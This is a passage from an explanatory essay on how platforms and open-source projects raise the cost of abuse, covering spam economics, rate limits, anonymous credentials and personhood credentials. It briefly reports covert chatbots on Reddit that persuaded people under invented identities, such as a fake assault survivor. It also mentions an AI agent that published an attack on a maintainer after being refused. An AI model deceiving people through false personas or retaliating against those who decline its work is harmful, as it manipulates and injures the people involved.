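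The bots were three to six times as persuasive as human commenters, according to PC Gamer's *Outraged Redditors discover they have been subject to a secret chatbot experiment*. People on r/changemyview publicly mark the comments that changed their minds, which gives researchers a convenient measure of persuasion. The bots' effect was far larger than that of the covert chatbot in the eight-week experiment on basic income, but members of r/changemyview have asked strangers to change their minds. The human commenters also include people who wrote a quick reply and did not invent a life story to support it. Outsiders cannot easily check the result because the university has said the researchers will not publish it.

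According to Willison in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, a researcher read each comment before it went up to make sure it was not harmful. At a minute each, that would have taken about 28 hours. An attacker who did not care about harm could skip this step and spend almost no human time on the comments.

The main ethical objection was that nobody had agreed to take part. Telling members beforehand would have spoiled the measurement, so the study needed a different design that allowed for consent. The false identities made this worse, because someone who discussed their own assault with a supposed fellow survivor had confided in a program, and the invented Black critic of Black Lives Matter misrepresented a real group of people to the forum.

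The university at first stood by its approval of the study but gave the lead researcher a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). It later began investigating how the researchers had carried out the study. Reddit's chief lawyer called the experiment "improper and highly unethical" and said the company was considering legal action, according to 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment*.

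The researchers argued with people but did not harass them. A harasser could use the same method to get a group of accounts with plausible histories accepted in a victim's community before starting an attack. A check on account age or reputation would not stop these accounts, because they would have earned their standing with comments that people liked.

### How open-source projects responded

Maintainers of free software similarly depended on effort. Someone who wanted to change a program had to understand it first, which kept out most people who had nothing useful to offer. Coding agents removed this filter. In response, matplotlib required that a human understand each contribution, and other projects changed the reward for contributing or the rules on who may contribute.

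The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, paid rewards for reports of security flaws from 2019 until the end of January 2026. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, said that fewer than one in twenty of the reports it received in 2025 described a real vulnerability. Herley's condition explains why bad reports multiplied. If a worthless report has a one in 50 chance of earning $500, it is worth $10 on average, so many people would write one if it took a minute but nobody would if it took ten hours.

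Ending curl's payments for security reports reduces the gain from a bad report without making one harder to write. Honest researchers also lose the money, but they face no new checks. Banning AI would have been a worse solution for curl, because in 2025 the security researcher Joshua Rogers used AI tools to find flaws that led to dozens of fixes. But curl's approach does little for victims of harassment, since nobody is paying their attackers and victims cannot take away the satisfaction attackers get from hurting them.

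In February 2026, GitHub added settings that let a project refuse all pull requests or accept them only from people it has given special access. Projects could already temporarily exclude accounts less than a day old. The new settings are effective, but a project that uses them permanently has no obvious way to discover new contributors.

Mitchell Hashimoto, who created the terminal program Ghostty, released a tool called Vouch the same month to deal with this problem. It screens contributors by requiring approval from someone the project already trusts, rather than relying on the effort of writing code. On Ghostty, a newcomer first posts a short request in their own words, explaining what they want to change and why. If a maintainer finds it convincing, they reply with a one-word command, and software adds the newcomer's username to a public text file. When someone opens a pull request,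 an automatic check closes it if their name isn't in the file. Maintainers can also "denounce" a user, which marks them in the file as blocked. A project can choose to apply the approvals and denunciations in other projects' files.

Maintainers save time by reading a paragraph from each would-be contributor before deciding whether to read the code. Suppose 100 strangers want to contribute and 20 of them have something worthwhile. Reviewing every contribution at 30 minutes each takes 50 hours. Reading 100 requests at two minutes each and then reviewing only the 20 good contributions takes a little over 13 hours. These figures are invented, and they assume that maintainers can tell from a paragraph who is worth their time, even though an agent can write a good paragraph too.

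Vouching also gives people something to lose, which a new account does not. A person trusted by several projects would risk that trust in all of them by misbehaving in one. A patient attacker can still earn this trust. In the XZ Utils case of 2024, someone using the name Jia Tan contributed to a compression library for more than two years and became one of its maintainers before hiding a back door in it. An AI agent would make those two years of work much less laborious.

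Vouch would not have prevented the attack on Scott Shambaugh. MJ Rathbun published it on its own blog after a refusal, and a project that uses Vouch refuses more strangers than one that does not. Automatic refusals might, however, give an agent no particular person to blame. A maintainer with a grudge could also use shared denunciations to damage someone's reputation in every project that reads the list, and the person denounced would have to appeal to each one.

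It is hard to estimate how much Vouch deters honest newcomers because nobody has yet studied it as Hill and Shaw studied the wikis. A simple registration form there was enough to lose a third of the good edits, and asking a stranger for permission and waiting for an answer is more discouraging than a form. But somebody who has spent a weekend on a new feature will probably not mind writing a paragraph about it. The people most likely to give up are those with a five-minute correction to offer and those who find it hard to introduce themselves in English. Many regular contributors began with a correction that small, so a project could lose some of its future maintainers without noticing.

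## Charging or limiting each message, from email to anonymous tokens

Registration and vouching require work only once, when somebody joins. A service can also charge for each message or limit how many each person may send. Engineers have discussed both ideas since the 1990s because email made sending messages almost free, decades before language models did the same for writing them.

### What a spammer earns per message

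Spam pays if

response rate × profit per sale > cost per message

In spring 2008 a group of computer scientists measured the response rate to spam from inside the Storm botnet, a network of computers that criminals had secretly taken over and used to send it. The criminals sent instructions to these machines through relays. The researchers ran some of the relays and changed the links in the outgoing emails, so that people who clicked on a pharmacy advertisement reached a harmless copy of the shop. The copy showed an error message at the checkout, and the researchers counted each visit to that page as a sale.

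| Pharmacy campaign, 26 days | Number |
|---|---|
| Emails sent | 347,590,389 |
| Emails that mail servers accepted (estimate) | 82,700,000 |
| Visits to the shop | 10,522 |
| Attempted purchases | 28 |

Storm's spam campaign made one sale for every 12.4 million emails. The orders came to $2,731.88, or about $7.86 per million emails. Hiring someone to send spam cost nearly $80 per million at the time, so an advertiser who paid that price would have lost a lot of money. The researchers suspected that Storm's owners were running the campaign themselves, on other people's computers, where an extra million emails cost them practically nothing. The researchers had tapped about 1.5% of the network and estimated that the whole network brought in about $7,000 a day. That estimate is rough because it is based on only 28 purchases.

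A business like this is extremely sensitive to price. A charge of a thousandth of a cent per email would have come to $10 per million emails, more than Storm earned from them. The same charge would cost a harasser one cent for a thousand threats. Spammers need to send millions of messages to earn anything, but a harasser may need only ten, so a charge that makes spam unprofitable can be far too low to deter harassers.

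### Paying with computing time

In 1992 Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed that people should pay for email with computing time instead of money. The sender's computer would solve a puzzle for each message, as evidence that the sender thought it worth receiving. This is called proof of work. Dwork and Naor's scheme needed a central authority with a secret key, but hashcash, which Adam Back invented independently in 1997, does not. It works as follows:

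1. The sender's computer writes a line of text containing the recipient's address, the time and an arbitrary number.
2. It runs the line through a hash function, which turns any text into a string of ones and zeros that nobody can predict without doing the calculation.
3. If the result does not start with the required number of zeros, the computer changes the arbitrary number and tries again.
4. When a line works, the computer attaches it to the email.
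5. The recipient's computer hashes the line once to check it, and rejects it if the address is wrong, the time is too old or the same line has arrived before.

The chance that a result starts with k zeros is 1 in 2ᵏ, so the sender needs 2ᵏ attempts on average. If k is 20, the sender makes about a million attempts, while the recipient can check the result in one. A spammer cannot reuse the work for another victim because the line contains the recipient's address.

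Laurie and Clayton, in *“Proof-of-Work” Proves Not to Work* (2004), calculated how hard the puzzle would have to be. They began with a spammer who buys computers. Each machine cost about $1 a day, including electricity and an internet connection, and the spammer would want to earn another $1 a day from it. Spammers were charging their clients about 0.005 cents per email. Laurie and Clayton thought the price could return to its earlier peak of 0.1 cents if puzzles made spam scarcer. At their assumed response rate of 0.003%, an advertiser would then pay $33 per sale, which was affordable for someone selling fake medicines for $59.95 that cost $2.50 to make. At 0.1 cents each, 2,000 emails bring in the $2 that the spammer needs. The puzzle must therefore take long enough to stop a machine from sending 2,000 emails a day:

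86,400 seconds ÷ 2,000 = 43.2 seconds per email

Owners of a botnet do not pay for their machines, so Laurie and Clayton also calculated how to limit a million hijacked computers. People were sending about 25 billion legitimate emails a day. To keep spam down to 1% of that, or 250 million emails, each hijacked computer could send only 250:

86,400 seconds ÷ 250 ≈ 346 seconds per email

The average computer sent about 60 legitimate emails a day, not counting mailing lists, so these puzzles would have taken it nearly six hours a day. Many people sent far more than the average. Laurie and Clayton found, from the records of about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider, that the harder puzzle would have stopped 1.56% of them from sending their usual daily email, and the easier one 0.62%. Many people could not solve puzzles in advance because they switched on their computers only shortly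 before using them. Counted by the hour instead of the day, the harder puzzle would have held up 13% of legitimate senders and the easier one 5%.

The 43-second figure now looks too high. Storm's response rate was about 370 times lower than the one Laurie and Clayton assumed, though filters had removed most of its emails. At Storm's revenue per email, a spammer who paid $2 a day for each machine would have needed to send over 250,000 emails a day from it to break even, and a puzzle lasting a third of a second would have prevented that. But Storm's owners were not paying for machines, so the calculation for hijacked computers applies. Dwork later agreed that hijacked computers made proof of work unusable against spam, according to the internet-industry site CircleID.

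Adam Back replied to Clayton in 2004 that hashcash did not have to be compulsory. Back was using it to reduce filters' mistakes, so that an email with a solved puzzle was less likely to end up in the spam folder. Used this way, hashcash helps some honest senders and blocks nobody, but stopping spam still depends mostly on the filter.

Even the 346-second puzzle would hardly inconvenience a harasser. A computer would need just under an hour a day to solve the puzzles for ten threats, and the harasser could do something else in the meantime.

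### Filters and the reputation of senders

Email providers contained spam mainly by judging the message and the computer that sent it. The Storm researchers added test accounts to the mailing lists to measure how many pharmacy emails reached an inbox. Gmail let through about one in 15,000, Yahoo about one in 58,000, and Hotmail none. These figures come from one campaign over a few weeks, but they help explain why so few people saw the advertisements.

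Reputation systems keep track of which computers have sent spam before. One widely used blocklist listed machines that had sent mail to spam traps, email addresses that exist only to attract spam. Of the roughly 41,000 Storm machines whose deliveries the researchers could follow, 81% appeared on this list at some point. Of the machines that were added only after they received their instructions, half were listed within an hour and a half. Some mail servers rejected nearly everything from listed machines, while others seemed to ignore the list.

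According to CircleID's description of work by Camp and Liu, a computer sending email for the first time is more than 95% likely to be sending spam. Camp and Liu suggested giving new senders hard puzzles and established senders easy ones. This would have spared most of the people in Laurie and Clayton's data the hard puzzles, though Laurie and Clayton expected such combined schemes to be complex and fragile.

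Filters and blocklists reduce the response rate to spam, which hurts the spammer just as much as raising the cost of sending it would. They burden honest senders very little as long as the filter seldom makes mistakes.

### Quarantining abuse

PEN America and the nonprofit Consumer Reports developed a proposal to treat abuse like spam, an idea PEN America traces to the journalist Sarah Jeong's 2015 book *The Internet of Garbage*. Platforms already use software to hide or delete some abuse for everybody. Under the proposal, each person would have their own filter and could set how strict it is. Consumer Reports' *Digital Harassment* also recommends a single page for reviewing what the filter has caught, warnings about particularly dangerous messages, and ways to save evidence or have someone else read the messages.

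This would help most against floods of insults. If a thousand accounts insult someone who never opens the folder, the attacker wastes the effort and the target loses almost no time. It also lets the target benefit from automation, since a language model can read a thousand messages as easily as it can write them.

However, abuse is harder to recognise than spam. A spammer has to include a link or some other way to pay and send much the same offer to millions of people, so one person's complaint helps to protect everyone else. A harasser can send a single message with no link. "You looked nice at the station today" is friendly from a colleague but frightening from a former partner who is supposed to be in another city. The filter could learn to treat that sender's messages differently, but only if it can identify a new account as belonging to the same person.

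Filtering mistakes are also more serious. PEN America accepts that some people need to go through ordinary insults to find credible death threats. If a filter flags 90% of real threats and someone receives two, the chance that it misses at least one is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%, and a missed threat may go unread among the insults. A friend could check the folder, but that passes the distress to the friend. A strict filter may also hide fair criticism from a reader, or a source's first message to a journalist.

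The folder should at least keep the messages filtered into it, because they can become evidence, as saved messages did in the Florida case where OpenAI alerted the FBI.

A victim's inbox filter can't help with material that the attacker sends to other people. MJ Rathbun published its attack on its own blog, Grok's users posted sexual images in public threads, and Strahler sent fake videos to a woman's co-workers. An employer's filter might catch an anonymous accusation, but the person accused has no control over that filter and may never learn of the message. PEN America and Consumer Reports present quarantine as one of several measures to use alongside the platforms' own moderation. But PEN America notes that platforms made large cuts to their safety teams in 2023, and that Meta has since scaled back automated moderation and now relies more on user reports.

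### How services limit messages now

A rate limit caps how many actions an account, device or person may take in a given time. It is meant to allow ordinary use while stopping anyone who posts a thousand times an hour. To apply one, a service has to recognise when requests come from the same source. If people are logged in, it can count by account. Otherwise it usually relies on the network address and on fingerprinting, which combines enough details of the browser and device to identify a visitor.

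Fingerprinting works better for some people than for others. *Anonymous credentials* (2025), by Cloudflare, a company that protects many websites from unwanted traffic, says that sites are more likely to block people who hide their network address with a VPN, and that people on phones have particular trouble with the picture puzzles meant to keep out bots. Agents make fingerprinting even less useful. Thousands may run on identical software in one company's data centre, so a website that blocks a malicious agent's address may also block everyone using the same company's agents to order a pizza.

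Requiring everyone to log in with a real identity would solve this, but it would also let the website record everything each person does there. Engineers have therefore looked for a way to count a person's requests without identifying the person.

### Privacy Pass tokens

Privacy Pass is an internet standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). One party checks the user, an issuer signs tokens, and a website accepts them. The party that checks the user could be an AI company where the user has an account. The issuer might sign 100 tokens per user per hour, and each request to the website uses up one token.

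The tokens stay anonymous because the issuer signs them without seeing them. In the version based on the RSA cipher, the issuer has a public key, made up of the numbers N and e, and a secret key d. The user's device picks a random number m as the token and another random number r to disguise it, then sends

m′ = m × rᵉ mod N

"Mod N" means the remainder after dividing by N. The issuer signs m′ by raising it to the power d. Because of how RSA keys work, the result equals mᵈ × r mod N. The device divides this by r to get mᵈ mod N, a valid signature on m. When the device later spends the token, the website checks the signature and makes sure that nobody has used m before. The issuer has never seen m, so it cannot tell which user received that token, even if it works with the website.

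Cloudflare lists several drawbacks. The device has to fetch every token separately, and a thousand of them take about 500 kilobytes of data. Two websites that see the same token can tell they have the same visitor, so the device needs different tokens for each site. Once the issuer has signed a batch, nobody can cancel it, so an abuser can keep using the tokens until they run out.

### An anonymous credential with a cap

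An Anonymous Rate-Limited Credential, or ARC, replaces the batch with a single credential that its holder can use a fixed number of times. *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials Cryptography* (Yun, Wood and Faz-Hernandez, 2026) sets out the mathematics. A forum could, for example, allow each member 20 anonymous posts a day.

To obtain the credential, the member's device generates a secret number k, encrypts it, and sends the encrypted number to the forum with a proof that it has done this correctly. The forum certifies the encrypted number without learning k.

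For each post, the device chooses a number i that it has not used that day, from 0 to 19, and calculates a tag:

t = H(c) / (k + i)

Here c is a description of the occasion, such as the forum's name and the date, and anyone can calculate H(c) from it. (The division is a special operation on an elliptic curve.) The device sends the tag with a zero-knowledge proof, which proves that the tag comes from a certified k and an i below 20 without revealing either number. The forum accepts the post if the proof is valid and the tag is new. Different values of i give tags that look unrelated, so the forum cannot tell whether 20 posts came from one member or from 20.

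On the twenty-first post, the device has no numbers left. If it tries i = 20, it cannot produce a valid proof. If it reuses an earlier i, it gets the same tag as before, so the forum refuses the post and can tell that the two attempts came from the same member. The next day c changes, and the device can start again from 0.

Issuing and checking these credentials takes little computing. Cloudflare measured about 1.3 milliseconds of server time to issue an ARC good for 1,000 uses, compared with 99 milliseconds to sign 1,000 tokens of an efficient single-use type. Checking each use took less than a millisecond. But the website needs the issuer's secret key to check them, so unrelated organisations cannot easily accept each other's credentials.

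A related design, Anonymous Credit Tokens (ACT), works more like a prepaid card. *Anonymous Credit Tokens* (Schlesinger and Katz, 2026) describes credits that a user can spend without the issuer being able to link one transaction to another. After each transaction, the server issues a new credential for the remaining balance. *Anonymous Credit Tokens Privacy Pass Integration* (Schlesinger) points out that the server can respond to abuse by refusing to return the balance. It could also require more credits for suspicious requests. However, the user has to wait for each new credential before making another request.

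### The state of the standards

The IETF's working group stopped developing ARC on 22 July 2026 because it could not find an attractive version that would keep users anonymous against quantum computers, according to the document history of *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials* (Faz Hernandez, Yun and Wood, 2026).

Patton (2026) explains in *Late binding with PQ privacy* that a powerful enough quantum computer could work backwards from a tag to the value of k + i. Two tags from one member of the forum would give values less than 20 apart, whereas the values for different members would almost never be so close, because k is enormous. Anyone who had stored old tags could then group them by author, which would be a serious problem for someone who has posted anonymously about an abusive partner. Patton thinks such computers might exist as early as 2029. Ordinary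 Privacy Pass tokens and ACT do not have this weakness, though a quantum computer could forge them. Forgery can only begin once the computer exists, but the loss of anonymity would also affect everything posted before then.

ACT is at an earlier stage of the standards process. The February 2026 version of *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Credit Tokens* (Schlesinger and Meunier, 2026) is an individual submission, which the working group has not adopted.

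The simpler tokens are in wide use. Cloudflare has used Privacy Pass since 2019 and handles billions of tokens a day, according to a second-hand summary in sysdesign-wiki's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026). David Schinazi wrote in a mailing-list discussion, *Whether to advance the Extensions and Public Metadata drafts* (April 2026), that Google uses an extended form of Privacy Pass in production. Schlesinger says that Cloudflare and Google are exploring ACT to limit AI agents, and that Chrome and Firefox are looking at how similar technology could work on the web. These projects manage web traffic, and none has tested whether anonymous credentials reduce harassment.

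Anonymity also makes it harder to deal with abusers. IETF's *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (2026), a draft for identifying agents, warns that anonymous authentication is incompatible with any control that depends on knowing who the abuser is, including blocklists. Someone who never wants to hear from a particular person again needs that kind of control.

### The price of another account

Limits of either kind, anonymous or not, count accounts or credentials, and an attacker can get more of those. Suppose each account can send r messages before it reaches its limit or the service closes it, and a new account costs p dollars. Sending M messages then takes M/r accounts and costs

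pM/r

Halving the per-account limit doubles what the attacker pays, and so does doubling the price of an account. If accounts are free, the attacker pays nothing, however strict the limit is.

Most large platforms send a code to a phone number before they open an account, and an industry sells access to numbers that can receive these codes. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index tracks the industry's prices for more than 500 platforms. The table's prices for 1,000 messages are based on averages for the year to July 2025 from the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025).

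| Average price of one verification | 100 messages per account | 10 per account | 1 per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, worldwide: $0.10 | $1 | $10 | $100 |
| All platforms, US numbers: $0.26 | $2.60 | $26 | $260 |
| WhatsApp, worldwide: $1.02 | $10.20 | $102 | $1,020 |
| All platforms, Japanese numbers: $4.93 | $49.30 | $493 | $4,930 |

These figures leave out some costs. When the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, one large supplier's phone numbers worked 21% of the time, and another's more than 90%. If the supplier does not refund failures, each working number costs the listed price divided by the success rate, so a $0.26 number really costs $1.24 at the lower rate and about $0.29 at the higher. The more reliable numbers came from physical SIM cards, which platforms cannot easily tell from an ordinary customer's. An attacker also needs network addresses that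 the platform has not blocked, and has to keep the accounts running.

Even so, Jon Roozenbeek, one of the researchers, told The Jerusalem Post that the costs were "absolutely trivial". That is fair for most platforms. Verifying fifty X accounts by phone would cost about $5, a quarter of the $20 guessed earlier for accounts, audience and expected punishment together.

Governments can affect these prices. The Cambridge researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and photo identification rules. In April 2025, when a British verification cost about $0.10, Britain passed a law against SIM farms, the banks of SIM cards that receive the codes. But Japan's rules do little to protect Facebook and Instagram users there, because an attacker can register with a cheap foreign number and most people will not notice. WhatsApp and Telegram show the number, so an attacker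 who wants to look local has to buy a local one. That may be why verification prices on those two apps rose by 15% and 12% on average in the month before national elections, while the researchers found no such link on Facebook or Instagram.

### X's one-dollar fee

A platform can raise p directly by charging for accounts. On 17 October 2023, X began a trial in New Zealand and the Philippines. People opening an account on the web had to verify a phone number and then pay about $1 a year to post, reply, like or repost, according to X's *Not A Bot* (2023). Those who did not pay could still read posts, watch videos and follow accounts. X said the fee was meant to reduce spam and bots and was "not a profit driver" (Fortune, 2023). Elon Musk called it the only way to fight bots without blocking real users (TechFinitive, *X introduces $1 Not A Bot fee to fight spam*).

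X's $1 fee to post can work without identifying bots, although HotHardware's *Musk's X Is Testing A $1 'Not A Bot' Fee To Post* correctly objected that paying a dollar proves only that someone is willing to pay a dollar. With verification at $0.10, the fee raises the price of an account to $1.10, so a thousand messages at ten per account would cost $110 instead of $10. This could ruin a spammer with Storm's margins and might put off someone who is only annoyed, but a government that pays hundreds of staff would barely notice. The need for a payment card may have mattered more than the dollar, since cards are harder to obtain in bulk than phone numbers and easier to trace.

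X promised to share results "soon", and that promise was still on its page in July 2026, but it does not seem to have published any, so nobody outside the company can say whether the fee worked. The results would have been hard to interpret anyway, because X introduced phone verification at the same time as the fee and exempted existing accounts, which people could buy to avoid paying it.

### One message a day

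A limit has to be higher than ordinary use to avoid blocking ordinary people, and a stalker can stay well below it. The man indicted in Massachusetts allegedly made at least 40 calls and texts in 52 days, fewer than many people send to a friend. Under a cap of 20 messages a day, he would have used less than 5% of his allowance. The messages were threatening because they all went to one person who did not want them, and a count of his total messages would not show that.

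A service could instead limit each stranger to one message per recipient until the recipient replies. An anonymous credential could enforce this. If the occasion c in the tag is "a first message to Alice" and the cap is one, a second message from the same credential produces the same tag as the first, and the service refuses it without learning who sent it. No one has tried this on a large scale, but it would burden honest people very little, since a journalist's source or a lost relative could still get one message through.

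The stalker would then need a new account for each message, so r would be 1. At $0.10 per account, one message a day for a year would cost $36.50, or about $400 with X's fee added. Some people with a mild grudge would give up at that price, though James Florence, who kept up his harassment for 16 years, probably would not have. Where accounts are free, as the phone numbers in the Massachusetts case allegedly were, the messages would still cost nothing.

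The same rule would restrict an agent that approaches a thousand strangers only if the service also capped how many strangers each account could write to. With a cap of ten, the operator would need 100 accounts, which would cost about $10 on X. To raise that cost much further, the service would have to make accounts expensive for everyone or find a way to stop one person from getting 100 of them.

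### Whom fees exclude

A dollar a year is little money to most New Zealanders but more to many Filipinos, who paid 42.51 pesos in X's trial. Needing a card is probably a bigger obstacle than the price, because many teenagers and poor people do not have one. A fee for each message would also fall hardest on people who write a lot for good reasons, such as volunteers who answer newcomers' questions. Laurie and Clayton's puzzles would similarly have burdened honest people who sent a lot of email. Proof of work also takes longer on old devices. In 2004, a puzzle that took a fast desktop computer ten seconds could take a handheld computer an hour or more, although researchers had by then designed puzzles on which the slowest machines took only four times as long as the fastest.

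Card payments are a particular problem for people who need to hide. Many of the abused women in Incogni's survey had deleted or restricted their accounts. A woman who starts again under another name would have to pay a second time and give the platform a card and phone number that link the new account to the old one. X's trial did not offer anonymous tokens, but a blind signature could prevent this link by letting her buy a token from an issuer that sees her card and spend it on a platform that does not.

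## Proof that an account belongs to one person

In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many people by controlling many accounts. In 2002 John Douceur, a researcher at Microsoft, showed that an online network has no realistic way to rule out these attacks unless some authority vouches that its members are distinct. Otherwise the network can only check that each account has something scarce behind it, such as computing time, a phone number or a dollar, and an attacker can get more of those.

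Puzzles meant to keep out software have the same weakness, because a person who passes once can pass again for a second account. They no longer keep out software either. *Personhood Credentials* (Ide and Sharma, 2025) cites one study in which bots solved such puzzles faster and more accurately than people, and another in which only 48.5% of people passed on the first try.

Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, proposed a digital credential that shows a website that its holder is a real person without revealing who. The group came from OpenAI, Microsoft, several universities and other organisations. The credential must meet two requirements. First, each issuer gives a person at most one credential, and either lets it expire or checks from time to time that the same person still holds it. Second, the holder has a different pseudonym on each service, and nobody can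 link these pseudonyms through the credential, even if the issuer and the services pool their records. The issuer could be a government, a charity or a company, and it need not use biometrics.

### From enrolment to a lasting ban

Suppose a woman who has left an abusive partner wants to join a support forum that allows one account per person. In the design that Adler and colleagues sketch, it would go roughly like this:

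1. She shows an issuer her passport. The issuer checks that nobody has already enrolled with that passport number, and marks it as used.
2. Her phone creates a secret key and a matching public key. The issuer adds the public key to its list of valid keys without recording whose it is.
3. When she joins the forum, her phone sends a zero-knowledge proof that it holds the secret key to one of the public keys on the list. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.
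4. Her phone also sends a number called a nullifier, and the proof shows that it calculated this number correctly.
5. The forum stores the nullifier with her new account and refuses any later application that comes with the same one.

The nullifier is

n = H(k, s)

where k is her secret key, s is the name of the service and H is a one-way calculation like the hash function in hashcash. The same person always produces the same n on the same forum, but an unrelated n everywhere else. (Anonymous rate-limited credentials use a similar tag to count posts.) If the forum bans her, it keeps the nullifier on file, and a new username or email address will not get her back in.

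A service could also allow each person several accounts, say three, that it cannot link to one another. Someone could then keep a support group separate from a professional profile, but a ban on one account would not affect the other two.

Lost phones are a problem for lasting bans. If the issuer replaces a lost credential with one that has a new secret key, the holder's nullifiers change and every ban lapses, so a banned harasser can escape bans by reporting a lost phone. The issuer could prevent this by restoring the old key, but someone would then have to keep a backup or a record that connects the person to the key. Adler and colleagues acknowledge a trade-off between privacy and easy recovery, and suggest that issuers might accept an imperfect recovery process if credentials expire quickly. For bans, though, quick expiry only helps if the renewed credential keeps the old key.

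### Passports, irises and friends

An issuer has to establish that an applicant has not enrolled before. The table compares the three main ways to do this.

| Evidence | Error it risks | Who is excluded | Who holds power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government documents | Someone with two passports enrols twice, or a forgery gets through | About 850 million people without official ID | The state, which can refuse documents or invent people |
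| Iris scans | The system mistakes a newcomer for an existing member, or fails to recognise a member who enrols again | People who live far from a scanner, cannot use one or refuse to | Whoever builds the scanners and controls the data |
| Vouching | Someone enrols twice through separate circles of friends | People with few contacts in the system | The first members, who decide whom to trust |

Identity documents are the easiest basis for this proof, because many passports contain a chip with digitally signed data that a phone can read. American driving licences often lack such a chip, so online services rely on photographs of them, which image generators can fake.

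Iris scanning has to be extraordinarily accurate because the issuer compares each newcomer with everyone already enrolled. If two different people's irises match by mistake with probability f, and N people have enrolled, the chance that the system wrongly turns a newcomer away is

1 − (1 − f)ᴺ ≈ Nf

With 18 million people enrolled, the chance of wrongly matching a new applicant to someone already enrolled stays below 1% only if f, the chance of a false match in a single comparison, is less than one in 1.8 billion. The issuer can reduce f by demanding a closer match, but it will then more often fail to recognise someone who has come back for a second credential.

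Vouching needs no documents or scanners, but systems that rely on it have stayed small. Proof of Humanity, for example, had roughly 17,000 members in 2022. Vouching also works poorly for victims of abuse, because a controlling partner may have cut them off from the friends who could vouch for them, or may be one of the few people who can.

### World ID and Europe's wallets in 2026

World ID, the largest system of this kind, uses iris scans. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, co-founded the company behind it, Tools for Humanity. To enrol, a person looks into a sphere called the Orb, which photographs their face and irises. *Prevent Double Human*, by the newsletter writer signumgc, describes a public event the writer attended, where nobody had to give a name and the Orb sent the data to the person's phone, then deleted its own copy.

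By July 2026, more than 39 million people had joined World's network and more than 18 million of them had visited an Orb, according to The Block's *World Foundation raises $52.5 million in WLD token sale with one-year lockup*. World had announced 6 million sign-ups two years earlier. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal figure of only about 1.1 million users in North America. An American platform that required an iris scan would therefore lose nearly all its users.

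Perhaps for this reason, World also offers weaker checks based on a selfie or a government document, and each service decides which to accept. Tinder is extending a trial from Japan to the United States so that people can show a real person is behind their profile, and DocuSign is testing World ID for digital signatures. EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026) reports that World's app reached more than 150 countries in October, but that its "Proof of Human" still requires an Orb.

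The video-call service Zoom uses World ID against impersonation. *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* (Torpey, 2026) describes how the system compares the Orb's picture of a participant with a live selfie and with frames from the call. If all three match, a badge appears on the participant's video. A check lasts 24 hours by default, and an employer can extend this to 30 days. Someone else could presumably use the account during that time. World and its partners do not seem to have published figures on whether these checks reduce abuse.

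Regulators have objected mainly to how World recruits people. It has given its own cryptocurrency to people who agree to a scan. Kenya's High Court ruled in May 2025 that the cryptocurrency had induced people to consent, and ordered World to delete their data. The Philippine privacy commission reached a similar conclusion in October 2025. Colombia ordered a shutdown around the same time, and heise online's *Data protection violation* mentions earlier action in Indonesia and Brazil. In November Thailand told the company to stop scanning and delete 1.2 million people's iris scans, according to The Record's *Thailand bans World iris scans, orders company to delete data* (2025). Biometric Update's *Thailand shuts down World iris scanning operation, orders deletion of biometrics* reports that the company paused its scans there but planned to challenge the order in court.

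Hong Kong's privacy commissioner called World's collection of face and iris images "unnecessary and excessive". Bavaria's data protection authority found that World had broken EU privacy law and ordered it to delete iris data, according to CADE Project's *Privacy concerns force Worldcoin to erase iris scan data*.

Deletion orders conflict with the limit of one credential per person. An issuer that erases someone's iris code can no longer tell whether that person has enrolled before. Unless the issuer also cancels the old credential, the person could get a second one. A right to be forgotten, which Adler and colleagues suggest as a safeguard for users, creates the same problem.

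European governments are using official documents instead. A 2024 EU regulation requires every member state to offer a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026. The wallet is a phone app that stores official documents and lets people prove a single fact from them, such as being over 18. Very large platforms that require people to log in must accept it from anyone who wants to use it. That could give Europe far more potential holders of a personhood credential than World has, but a wallet can serve as one only if it also provides unlinkable pseudonyms. It cannot do that if it shows two websites the same signed document.

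Private identity apps that use biometrics face legal trouble in Europe too. Yoti withdrew its Digital ID app from Spain in September 2026 after a €950,000 fine, though an appeal could bring it back (Rijo, 2026, *Yoti halts its Digital ID app in Spain on September 10*).

### Which harassers it would stop

Personhood credentials would help most against attacks that need many accounts, such as the hate raids on Twitch. If Twitch accepted credentials from only one issuer and allowed one account per person, a raider working alone could enter a channel restricted to verified people with only one account instead of dozens. A site like Digg could similarly count one vote per person.

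Credentials would also help against a harasser who keeps opening new accounts. If Grindr had required one, blocking the first fake profile of Matthew Herrick could have kept its creator out until he got hold of another person's credential. A platform could apply the same principle to blocks by individual users, so that a blocked person could not contact the same user under a new name. For many victims, this would be more useful than any limit on the number of messages.

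James Florence would have been harder to stop. He averaged about two accounts per platform, so a limit of one per platform would have removed only about half of them. He could still have posed as his victims, because a personhood credential confirms that a person opened the account but doesn't confirm their name. Adler and colleagues acknowledge this and expect the threat of a lasting ban to deter impersonators.

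The limit would hardly affect a state. The Chinese police official who used ChatGPT claimed there were about as many operators in one province as accounts on foreign platforms, so the operators could have verified nearly all of these accounts with their own credentials. A government that issues credentials can also create them for people who do not exist. A platform could keep these out only by refusing all of that government's credentials, including those of real citizens.

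Lasting bans also make false complaints more damaging. If the Chinese operators' complaints had led X to ban Hui Bo and tie the ban to a credential, Hui could not have opened a new account under another name. X could reduce the risk by counting only one complaint per verified person, but it would still need a human to review appeals.

A credential also doesn't ensure that a human is writing, because someone can verify an account and then let an agent run it. A service can forbid this, but Adler and colleagues admit that the service may struggle to detect it, except through clues such as activity at all hours. The operator of the agent MJ Rathbun could have verified its one GitHub account in a minute.

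### Renting other people's credentials

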